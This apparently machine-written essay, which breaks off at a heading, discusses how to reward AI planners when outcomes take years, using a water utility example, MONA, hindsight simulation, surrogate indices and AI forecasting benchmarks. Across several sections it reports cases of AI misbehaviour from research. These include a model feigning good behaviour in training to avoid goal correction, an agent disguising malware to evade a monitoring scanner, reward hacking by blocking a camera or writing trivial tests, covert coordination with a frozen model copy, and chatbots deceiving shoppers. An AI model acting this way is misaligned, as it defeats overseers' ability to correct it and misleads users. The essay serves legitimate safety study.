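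Contrary to their claim, a stricter standard does not always improve the selected projects. It does if errors follow a bell curve, but not if a few errors are enormous. Suppose a spreadsheet mistake adds 50 to the forecast of one plan in a hundred, whatever its merit, and r is otherwise 0.9. Choosing from ten plans gives an expected true value of about 1.25. Choosing from a hundred gives only 0.98, because the chance that at least one plan has the mistake rises from 10% to 63%, and a plan with the mistake is always chosen. Both results still beat a random choice, which has an expected value of 0.

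Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. Pushing the measure further can be useless for the goal (the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and adds a benign case, in which the measure stops tracking the goal but the goal keeps improving.

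When forecast errors depend on the plans, choosing the plan with the highest forecast can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose plans that omit their running costs are worth 1 but are forecast to be worth 4, while plans that state them are worth 2 and are forecast to be worth 2. If the list contains equal numbers of each, a random choice is worth 1.5 on average, but choosing the highest forecast always gives a plan worth 1.

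In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model was trained with different judges. The table shows its benchmark scores before and after training. The untrained model is roughly equivalent to a random choice, since no judge had yet selected among its answers.

| Judge used in training | Medical benchmark | Instruction-following benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Normal judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
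| Judge with a bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Judge with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Training with the normal judge helped a little. On the medical tasks, the model trained with a bonus for certain words still beat the untrained model, so a flawed judge can be better than none. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise did worse than the untrained model, and on the instruction tasks every flawed judge had that effect. Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar with a strong, unaltered judge. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, but judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

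Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the harm could be much greater with more capable systems. They consider a system that pursues a fixed measure of outcomes that was built from limited information about what its designers want. Under their conditions, a system that acts at random is safe because it is too incompetent to do much damage. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over. A very capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal would find extreme ways to achieve it, most of them disastrous. Limiting its capability by the right amount would avoid the disaster and still produce useful results.

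The proof assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than what random behaviour produces, so anyone who doubts that can doubt the conclusion. It also concerns systems that know their environment far better than any current AI system does. Even without those assumptions, choosing plans by forecast can help at first but do harm as the search becomes more intensive.

The managers can check whether the forecasts still help them choose repair plans. They could carry out a few randomly chosen repairs alongside the highest-rated ones and compare the flow gauges after six months. If the random repairs save as much water, the forecasts have stopped helping and the managers should stop training the system on them. The same test for pricing reforms would take eight years and need several towns, and the system would keep learning from the forecasts in the meantime.

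## Deciding what to reward when outcomes are years away

To reward the pricing reform, the managers must either wait eight years for its results or judge it by something they can see sooner. Their options differ in how much forecasting they require, how soon the AI system gets feedback, and how a system could earn a high reward for a bad plan.

### Waiting for the outcome

If the managers wait for the outcomes, they don't have to forecast anything, but they get very little feedback. No group of towns could finish enough eight-year reforms to match the tens of thousands of human comparisons used to train InstructGPT.

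Outcomes also depend partly on luck. If droughts, elections and the local economy shift the final result by as much as the managers' forecast is typically off, the result is no better a guide to the plan's merit than the forecast was. However, a persuasive case for the plan can't change how much water the town saved, though it can mislead a forecaster.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, worries more about what such training would teach. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that tasks such as running a company for years reward a system for gathering money and influence, which help with almost any long-term goal. Doing these tasks well requires consistently pursuing distant goals, so enough training is likely to produce a system that does this. If its goals differ from its developers', it has a reason to behave well during training, because developers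 who noticed the difference would change its goals. It would then earn good outcomes whatever its goals were, so rewarding outcomes would no longer correct them.

In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, higher than for either of the other two routes to misalignment he considered. About two years later he still found it the most worrying of the three, although developers had barely begun such training. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he thinks experiments on the problem are only now becoming possible. The least certain step in the argument is from pursuing distant results to having goals that differ from the developers'. If the argument is right, the danger doesn't depend on eight-year feedback, because a system trained on tasks lasting weeks or months could learn to gather money and influence early, and that habit would help on longer tasks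 too.

The managers could add a monitor that penalises bad behaviour along the way, but training against a monitor can backfire. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make money using a computer and finds it can do this by emailing malicious software. A scanner of outgoing code would catch the first attempts, but if the scanner's penalty is part of the reward, a capable agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

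A longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for an AI system to influence the people who judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that can show a man conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 because he dislikes it, but it makes him a believer, so each later one scores 100. The system gains nothing from this over two steps, but over any longer period it is the best strategy. For a simple class of such cases, they prove that influencing someone is always the best choice over a long enough horizon if the average reward afterward is higher than the best average available without influence.

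Short horizons can be harmful as well. Misleading headlines win clicks now but lose readers' trust later, so only a system that optimises over a longer period has a reason to avoid them. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In the town, a system rewarded for residents' satisfaction each month might propose freezing the water charge while the pipes decay, while one rewarded over eight years would have time to persuade residents to accept brown tap water as normal.

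### Approving each step in advance

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, uses a short horizon for training and a long one for judgement. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's advance approval. The formula leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning adds up. If the system proposes metering every home, rᴵ might be a deduction for this year's cost and rᴬ the managers' forecast of the benefits. Whatever the meters show in year eight, the score for that proposal stays the same.

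The system therefore gains nothing from an early step whose only benefit is making a later score easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues call taking such steps multi-step reward hacking. They prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by persuading a person that a bad action is good.

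In the test-writing experiment mentioned earlier, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another AI model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program and received a second score based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the second score also counted towards the reward for writing the tests, so the model was rewarded for writing easy ones. Under MONA, only the first score counted towards that reward.

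Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, using the same scores for both. The models trained with MONA earned less total reward, but their programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Models tried trivial tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced that behaviour. The setting was artificial, because the task had just two steps and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. MONA also doesn't prevent a one-step trick in which the program checks for the expected tests and returns memorised answers.

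Another experiment used longer sequences of actions in a simple grid world. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with one box, it could push both into the hole and score twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, but the fully short-sighted agent with good approval did not.

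The researchers then made the approval worse by adding random noise to an accurate table of how useful each position was to an agent that behaved as intended. With more noise, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. But even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the job well and too short for it to learn to block the camera.

This is encouraging for people who must approve plans based on poor forecasts, but the noise in the grid world was random, while flaws in an evaluator's judgement could be consistent. The researchers could also tell which horizons were safe because they could see when an agent blocked the camera, but the utility's managers would have no similar way to detect a trick that nobody had thought of.

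### Who should give the approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. For the pricing reform, they would look like this:

1. The managers imagine finishing the reform themselves, and approve a step if it would help them do so.
2. The managers estimate how useful the step is, assuming that the system will carry on, but without watching what it does next.
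3. The managers ask a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The managers finish the reform themselves in a realistic simulation, and use the result.
5. The system finishes the reform in the simulation, and the managers use that result.
6. The system carries out the real reform, and the managers use the real result.

The last amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because the first would reject any plan that the managers couldn't complete on their own.

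Better forecasters can still lead managers to reward plans that game the measure being forecast. Traders betting on how much water the utility will report using would be right to back a plan that lowered the reported figure by under-reading the meters. The managers would see a high price and reward the plan without knowing why it scored well. Approval based on simulated results has the same fault. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of a model finish a simulated lending task and used the result as approval, the model learned to pass the copy information that it was supposed to leave out.

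Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained on outcomes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder until the game was over. An overseer would not have approved the move, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to use closer monitoring instead of MONA.

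When results take years, the managers probably lose less by rewarding only plans they can understand. AlphaGo could discover surprising moves because it could finish a great many games and learn who had won. A system that gets one result every eight years has almost no chance of discovering a surprising reform by trial and error. The managers lose more by applying the same rule to leak repairs, where they might learn within months that a strange method works.

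### How retraining can restore the long horizon

A system that considers only its next step can still act as if it planned for years. This happens when each step is scored by a prediction of a long-term measure, and the managers keep updating that prediction from the system's own results.

Suppose the system decides in the first year whether the town will measure leakage strictly or loosely, and in the second year whether to make real or cosmetic repairs. Real repairs score 5 under either measure. Cosmetic repairs score 0 under the strict measure but 7 under the loose one, because they are cheap and the loose measure can't distinguish them from real repairs.

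At first the system always makes real repairs, so the managers predict a score of 5 for both measures, and the system sometimes picks the loose one. When it does, it tries cosmetic repairs in the second year, earns 7 and learns to repeat them. The managers then update their predictions from the new results and predict 7 for the loose measure. From then on the system chooses that measure in the first year. It has learned a two-step trick even though it only chose the step with the best immediate score.

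This procedure is a standard one in reinforcement learning, called policy iteration. The algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action under the system's current behaviour,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the expected value of the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. It then switches to the action with the highest Q in every situation, estimates Q again, and repeats. If the estimates are exact and the problem is finite, it arrives at the best long-horizon behaviour. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted.

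This matters more the faster the loop runs. With eight-year outcomes, the managers could update their predictions only once in eight years. With a one-year measure they could update them eight times in that period, and with a simulator thousands of times. They can weaken the loop by asking whether they themselves understand why loose measurement would help the town. They can also update their forecasts from other towns' reforms instead of from plans that the system wrote, although this means ignoring evidence from their own town.

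### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of MONA. In their shopping experiment, chatbots trained on customers' immediate satisfaction learned to make false claims about products. The researchers attribute this to the timing of the ratings, which shoppers gave based only on what the chatbot had led them to expect.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. After a shopper decides, for example, a separate model works out whether the product meets her need. In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the shopper who rated the advice and the outcome. It compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, restaurants and online courses.

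The table shows the results for one of the two chatbots, Llama-2-7B, on shopping. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction | Average value of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

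A different training algorithm gave a similar result, with average values of −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for hindsight. The last row matters for practice because training on simulations from the chatbot's own model, a worse simulator, still removed most of the harm.

The study with 200 people tested versions of the other chatbot, Llama-3-8B. Of the people who used the version trained on immediate feedback, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the version trained on hindsight. People who gave the hindsight-trained version higher initial ratings tended to make better purchases, but there was no detectable relationship between ratings and purchases for the version trained on immediate feedback. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and received answers written in advance, so the study didn't test free conversation.

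The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N periods misses at most a share γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between two policies. With γ at 0.9 a year, a simulation could miss up to 81% of that difference if it stops after one year, and up to 39% if it stops after eight. A short simulation is enough for shoppers choosing a television, because they discover most of what matters about it as soon as they switch it on.

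Simulating the reform's outcome, however, poses the same forecasting problem. The shopping simulator only had to look up whether a television had the right resolution, while a simulator of the reform would have to predict how households respond over eight years, and someone would have to show that it could do so accurately.

It would also lose the property that makes hindsight safe. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't exploit a simulator's mistakes, because the chatbot's words don't affect how the simulator judges a product. But a simulator judging a plan has to work from the plan itself, so a system can learn to write plans that the simulator overrates. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

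### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers describe an AI system that earns reward for something its designers didn't want, but the failures differ. Liang and colleagues' chatbot misled its evaluator in one step. It gave its advice, the customer decided, and the chatbot had no further part, so showing the outcome exposed the lie without giving the chatbot another chance to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues considered systems that act several times before anyone scores the result. Rewarding the result then gives a system an incentive to use its early steps to set up a later trick.

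Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and think that, for future systems far more capable than people, it will be safer to keep advance approval and deal with misleading advice in other ways, such as giving the evaluator AI assistance. They don't test this against RLHS, and there is still little evidence that such assistance works on questions as open as an eight-year plan. Their own method does nothing to solve the shopping chatbot's problem, since a convincing lie gets high approval.

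An evaluator can decide whether to use hindsight by asking whether the system will act again before the outcome arrives. If it only writes the reform and people carry it out, hindsight is useful, at least for claims that the managers can check soon, such as the price of a meter or the time needed to install one. If the system will also run the billing, choose which streets get meters first and write the annual reports, rewarding it for the eight-year result gives it eight years in which to coordinate its actions. Using a different system for the later steps would not fully solve this, because the model in the lending task learned to coordinate with a frozen copy of itself. Human staff may be open to the same influence if the plan nudges them towards steps whose effects they don't recognise.

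### Early measurements in place of late ones

The managers can also forecast over a shorter period by using a proxy measure, an early quantity that stands in for a late outcome. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure to judge drugs meant to prevent strokes. For the reform, the managers might use the fall in household demand during the first year.

Economists combine several proxies into a surrogate index. Using data from places they have followed to the end, they fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements. They apply the formula to new places where only the early measurements exist. The difference between the predictions for places with and without the programme is its estimated long-term effect.

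With invented figures, records from older schemes might give

demand saved in year eight (%) = 2 + 1.2 × saving in year one (%) − 0.5 × share of bills unpaid (%).

The town first installs meters on half its streets, chosen at random. After a year, the metered streets have saved 8% and have 4% of bills unpaid, while the other streets have saved 1% and have 1% unpaid. The formula predicts year-eight savings of 9.6% on the metered streets and 2.7% on the others, so after one year the managers can estimate that the meters' effect in year eight will be 6.9 percentage points.

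The estimate relies on two assumptions. The first is that the meters affect demand in year eight only through the things measured in year one. That fails if households wait five years before replacing their washing machines with more efficient ones. The second is that the relationship found in the older towns still holds. The formula already allows for councils abolishing water charges as often as they did in those towns, so the estimate is too high if this council is more likely to abolish its charges.

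Rewarding an AI system on the index makes both assumptions less likely to hold, because the managers fitted the formula to towns where nobody was trying to raise the index. A system rewarded on it might propose a large one-off rebate for low water use in the first year, or cancel unpaid bills so that the share falls to zero. Either would raise the index but have little effect on demand in year eight.

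One safeguard is to keep a measure out of the reward. The managers could have staff read a random sample of meters by hand after two years, and use the readings only to decide whether to keep the system. This measure can be more expensive than one used in training, since they need it once rather than thousands of times. It would remain trustworthy for a while, because the system was never trained on it. But if the managers kept replacing systems until one passed, they would gradually be selecting for systems that do well on the measure.

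### Reviewing the plan in stages

The managers can also test the reform before committing to all of it. Suppose it is equally likely to gain the town 10 or lose it 6, depending on how households respond to the charge, so committing now is worth 2 on average. A one-year trial in a tenth of homes costs 0.5 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The trial would favor the reform in half of all cases, and the reforms that then went ahead would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 on average. Running the trial first would therefore raise the average value of the decision from 2 to 0.5 × 6.8 − 0.5 = 2.9.

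With these figures, the trial is worth its cost only if its answer is right more than about 69% of the time. It also shortens the forecast only for questions that can be answered within a year. The managers would learn how households react to their first bills, but not who will win the council elections in year six.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a form of MONA that suits this arrangement. It rewards the system for real results over a fixed number of steps, plus approval of the position it has reached by then. With one-year stages, the managers would reward the first year's savings as they appear and add their forecast for the other seven years. A year of meter readings would make that forecast better informed. Longer stages would give the managers more real results, but would also give the system more room for tricks that take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each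 step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, and well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm.

Judging a plan in stages can also give an AI system an incentive to manipulate the next review. If the first year's reward depends on what reviewers say in the second, the system has reason to put the trial water meters in large houses with gardens that need a lot of water, where savings are easy to achieve. The managers can prevent this by choosing the streets at random themselves and by not counting later reviewers' approval towards the reward for earlier steps.

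### Learning from plans that are already finished

Some plans that started years ago already have long-term results. The managers could collect old water reforms, show an AI system each plan and what people knew at the time, and ask it to predict the result. They could score the prediction immediately, even for a reform that took eight years.

Archives could probably supply thousands of one-year plans with known results, but far fewer eight-year reforms. Records are also often incomplete, as Vivalt found with economics trials.

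The system's training data may also include how an old reform turned out. If the managers follow Vivalt and use only results newer than the training data, they can test a model whose data end in early 2026 only on eight-year reforms begun in about 2018. Those data would still cover the pandemic and the rise in inflation, which nobody planning a reform in 2018 could have known about, so the model would look better at eight-year forecasts than it is.

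Old plans are also more useful for teaching prediction than for teaching planning. The archive shows how the reforms that towns adopted turned out, but not how a new reform proposed by the system would have turned out. The managers could use a trained predictor to score the new plan, but the people who wrote the old plans weren't trying to get a high score from a predictor. A system trained on those scores would move towards plans unlike any in the archive, where the predictor's errors are unknown.

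Another option is to train on tasks of increasing length and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. The remaining gap looks small on a logarithmic scale, since a month is more than six factors of ten longer than a second, and eight years is only about two factors of ten longer than a month. Training on steadily longer tasks would also weed out ways of reasoning that work only at short range. But a longer task may require a different approach. A hosepipe ban might reduce the town's water use this month, while reducing it for eight years depends on appliances, building and politics. Alignment researchers disagree about how well systems will generalise to longer tasks, and nobody can test this quickly because the longest tasks take years to produce results.

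### Choosing a reward for the pricing reform

The managers don't have to train the system on every score they give. They need an eight-year forecast to choose between the reform and the repairs, and they can shrink it to allow for the optimizer's curse. An error in the forecast then affects one decision, but if they also use the forecast as a reward, training could carry the same error into every later plan. If the forecast's reliability is only 0.2, as assumed earlier, leaving it out of training is probably safer.

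They could still reward the parts of the plan they can judge well, such as correct costs, legal steps, no obvious danger to the water supply, and a trial that would reveal a failure early. They could approve the trial in advance, choose the streets at random, and have someone other than the system read the meters. After a year they could use the surrogate index to decide whether to extend the scheme, and reward the system for how accurately it predicted the first-year readings. Rewarding accurate predictions is safe only if the system has no part in running the trial, since otherwise it could make its predictions come true.

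A system trained this way would learn to write careful reforms that, if they fail, fail early. It would learn much less about which reforms still work after eight years, so the managers would have to rely on other towns' records for that.

| What earns the reward | What someone must forecast | Time until feedback on the reform | What a system could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed outcome | Nothing | Eight years | The way the town measures the result, and every step the system takes before then |
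| Approval in advance | The benefits over all eight years | Days | Gaps in the managers' knowledge, and their trust in the system's own account |
| A simulated outcome | The same eight years, but the simulator does it | Minutes to days | Errors in the simulator, and multi-step tricks if the system also acts in the simulation |
| A proxy or surrogate index | Whether early results still predict late ones | About a year | Ways to move the early measure alone |
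| Results and approval at each stage | The value of the position at the end of the stage | A year per stage | What the next reviewers will see |
| Accurate predictions about finished plans | Whether old results apply to new plans | Immediate | Remembered results, and knowledge of events after the plan began |

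## Whether AI systems see further than their human judges

An AI system may be able to predict a plan's results better than the people who judge it. Suppose the water utility's managers have a list of pricing reforms that look equally good to them, but half would gain the town 10 and half would lose it 10. A system that can't tell them apart will propose a good one half the time, whatever its goals. If a system can tell them apart 80% of the time and its goal is to benefit the town, the town would gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If its goal were instead one that the bad reforms serve, the town would lose 6 on average, and the managers would notice nothing wrong with the proposal.

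The danger therefore depends on how much further ahead the system can forecast than the managers can. If neither can forecast water demand beyond two years, the system can't pick a reform for its effects in year eight.

Gaming the score takes much less foresight than forecasting how the plan will affect the town, because the system only has to predict what the managers will think of it. The system can practise that thousands of times in training.

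One way to narrow the gap would be to let another AI system do the judging, if AI systems forecast well enough.

### Language models against the best human forecasters

In 2025 the best language models forecast about as well as a crowd of amateurs and worse than experts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving them summaries of recent news. OpenAI's o3 had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.135. A human crowd had scored 0.149 in an earlier study, but on different questions. Metaculus had paid forecasters with strong records to answer some of the 464 questions, and they did significantly better than the models.

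The wording of the request also affected accuracy. When Lu gave o3 the same news but asked it to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the question, its score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. Managers who use a model to judge plans should therefore test whether its ratings change when they reword the request.

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tracks how AI models compare with human forecasters over time. Both forecast events that haven't happened yet, and the institute scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases of economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best model scored 0.102 and that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017, or about a year of AI progress.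 The institute expected the models to catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI models seem to have caught up with superforecasters a few months sooner than the institute had estimated. It announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" here means the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence on human performance is also thin. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, notes that the superforecasters' score rests on 57 resolved market questions and 521 database questions. The two groups count equally, so each market question carries about nine times the weight of a database question. When the institute published its earlier estimate, the superforecasters and the newest models had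 answered no questions in common, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

Market questions raise another doubt, because a forecaster can do well on them by repeating the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint self-published by Vaticinus Research, estimates how much information models add to that price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that they add almost none, that larger models do no better, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The human figure comes from only one round, so it is weak evidence about people. But the managers should take seriously the possibility that models know little beyond the market price, since their reform has no market price to repeat.

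Metaculus runs contests between people and AI systems. When it launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead. It projected that AI systems would overtake its community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

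A win against hundreds of entrants partly reflects luck, for the same reason that the best-looking of a hundred plans usually disappoints. Lu cites a calculation that in a contest of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He also says he changed his mind within a year and now thinks AI systems are close to the best people. Several AI systems near the top of one contest are better evidence of skill than a single winner, since they are less likely to have all been lucky.

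One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The money doubled almost sixteen times, or about once every two weeks, so most of the bets must have paid off quickly. This is weak evidence of typical results, because news coverage leaves out people who lost similar small stakes.

### Why long-range skill is still unknown

All of these results concern the near future, and none of them includes AI scores broken down by horizon. In Lu's tests, the average gap between forecast and answer was 38 days. Questions in a seasonal cup have to resolve within the season. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that these are mostly short-range. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in doubting AI forecasts,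 but this point rests on the questions' dates.

AI systems and human forecasters with equal scores at one month may not have equal scores at one year. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI systems might keep their accuracy as well as superforecasters do, or they might lose it faster if it comes mainly from reading the latest news. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such information goes out of date within weeks. But AI systems can also quickly look up historical base rates for every part of a question, which should help with long-range forecasts too.

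The direct way to test a long-range forecast is to wait for the outcome, but a five-year forecast made in 2026 resolves in 2031, when the system that made it will probably be obsolete. For the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog's author asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that American rates of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, noting among other reasons that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that a treatment would need trials, approval and wide use within fourteen years. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040. Even then, one question would hardly separate a good forecaster from a careless one, because if the rate doesn't halve, a forecast of 7% gets a Brier score of 0.005 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001.

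Researchers will need many long-range questions to compare AI systems with human forecasters. In Lu's tests, o3's score had a standard error of about 0.01 on several hundred questions. With 50 questions, the standard error would be between 0.025 and 0.03, larger than superforecasters' recent lead of 0.017. Comparing forecasters on identical questions removes some of this noise, but questions affected by the same pandemic or financial crisis add some back.

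#### How answers leak into tests on past events

Asking a model in 2026 about events from 2018 to 2023 would avoid the wait for outcomes, but its training data probably includes what happened, and telling it to pretend that the year is 2018 doesn't remove that knowledge.

Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking about outcomes that nobody knows yet. Lu used past questions, but only with models whose training data ended by the time the questions opened. The news articles could still have revealed outcomes, since a website can edit an old story after the event and keep the original date. Lu collected articles afterwards and filtered them by date for 334 questions, and collected them on the day each question opened for the other 130. The models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that little leaked through the news.

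Lu's method works only for short-range forecasts. If a model's training data end in January 2026, a researcher testing it in October 2026 has about nine months of outcomes that can't be in its training data. A clean test of five-year forecasts would need a model whose data end by October 2021. According to Lu, models of that era were often worse than someone who always says 50%, so researchers would learn nothing about current models from the test.

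Developers face a related problem when they tune their systems. The Hindustan Times describes how startups give their AI a snapshot of past information, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again. Human forecasters can't retry this way because they can't forget the answer. But if a developer tries a hundred sets of instructions on the same questions and keeps the best set, the system's score on those questions will overstate how good it is, just as the highest forecast among a hundred plans is too high. The developer needs to test the system on new questions.

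Another approach would be to train a model only on text written before, say, 2015, and score its forecasts of the following decade. Researchers would have to find and remove later text that was misdated to before the cutoff, and they would have less material to train on. The result would describe that model, not the larger ones managers would use.

### An AI judge for an eight-year plan

The managers need to know what would happen if they chose the reform, but the tests above mostly measure how well AI systems predict whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they misunderstood the conditional questions. Researchers told the blog's author that they expected gradual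 improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at this, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

In a more encouraging test by Vivalt, GPT-6 Astra predicted the effects of economics trials better than simple rules did. But a trial's registered plan describes exactly what the researchers will compare, which a proposal for a town rarely does. A model might predict trial effects well and still mistake what happens in towns with meters for what would happen if a particular town installed them.

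An AI judge may also make the same mistakes as the AI planner. In the earlier example with 50 reforms, the best-looking reform had an average forecast of 5 and a true value of 1, so 4 of the 5 was error. Suppose the planning system made those forecasts, chose that reform, and passed it to a judge whose errors are just as large. Let ρ be the correlation between the planner's errors and the judge's. The judge's average rating of the chosen reform is then

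1 + 4ρ.

If the judge's errors are unrelated to the planner's (ρ = 0), the judge rates the plan 1 on average, and the managers learn that the planner was too hopeful. At ρ = 0.5, the average rating is 3. If the judge is a copy of the planner and makes identical errors, the rating is 5, and the second opinion makes the managers more confident without giving them any new information.

Companies train language models on much of the same text, so two models probably share some mistaken assumptions about how households respond to prices. The Hindustan Times reports that the best forecasting systems combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer. This should remove errors that the models don't share, but if all of them overestimate the effect of water meters, they will probably agree and the error will remain.

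Human judges make different mistakes than AI systems do. When ρ is near zero, a person whose forecasts are somewhat worse than an AI's could still be the better check on a plan that an AI selected. The managers might benefit most from an AI judge if they ask it for evidence they can inspect, such as how many towns dropped water charges after an election, and then make their own forecast. Telling the Future says that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. It also says that these systems sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, and a person can sometimes catch such mistakes in a written argument.

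### The argument that long-range planning gains little

None of this shows that AI planners can forecast far ahead, and there is a serious argument that greater intelligence would not help them much. Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* responds to the fear that an AI system with long-term goals could defeat humanity.

Barak and Edelman separate work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that people can't assess with confidence until after carrying them out. An AI system with short-term goals does the first kind of work. They argue that people will have such systems on their side, so an AI system with long-term goals should be compared with people who have short-term AI assistants. They imagine two rival firms, one run by an AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers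 and advisers.

The AI-run firm would need better long-range strategies to win, but Barak and Edelman think it would gain little from them because large systems of people reacting to one another are chaotic. The skill needed to make the best possible forecast rises with the horizon at first, since there is more to work out. Past some finite horizon, nobody can beat simple rules, which take only modest skill to follow, so a far more intelligent planner would do no better than an ordinary one.

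They use chess to explain why they expect people to refuse such strategies anyway. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. They argue that a business plan that depends on so many branches would fail at the first surprise. A useful adviser gives a reason that people can follow. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the company's board could check later whether market share had risen.

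As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and earned three times as much. They argue that if raw reasoning power were what long-range leadership needed, leaders would come from the very top of the scale.

That evidence is weak, as several people pointed out in replies to the essay. Boards also choose leaders for experience, charm and connections, and selecting for those qualities lowers the average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. In the same data, heads of large companies score higher than heads of small ones. We also can't infer from data on Swedish men what a planner far beyond the human range would achieve.

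One premise of Barak and Edelman's essay is also out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it to train language models on research plans, programming and advice. Most of this training still uses tasks with quick feedback, which fits the essay's prediction that AI's advantage would be greatest on such tasks.

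### Where a better forecaster has an edge

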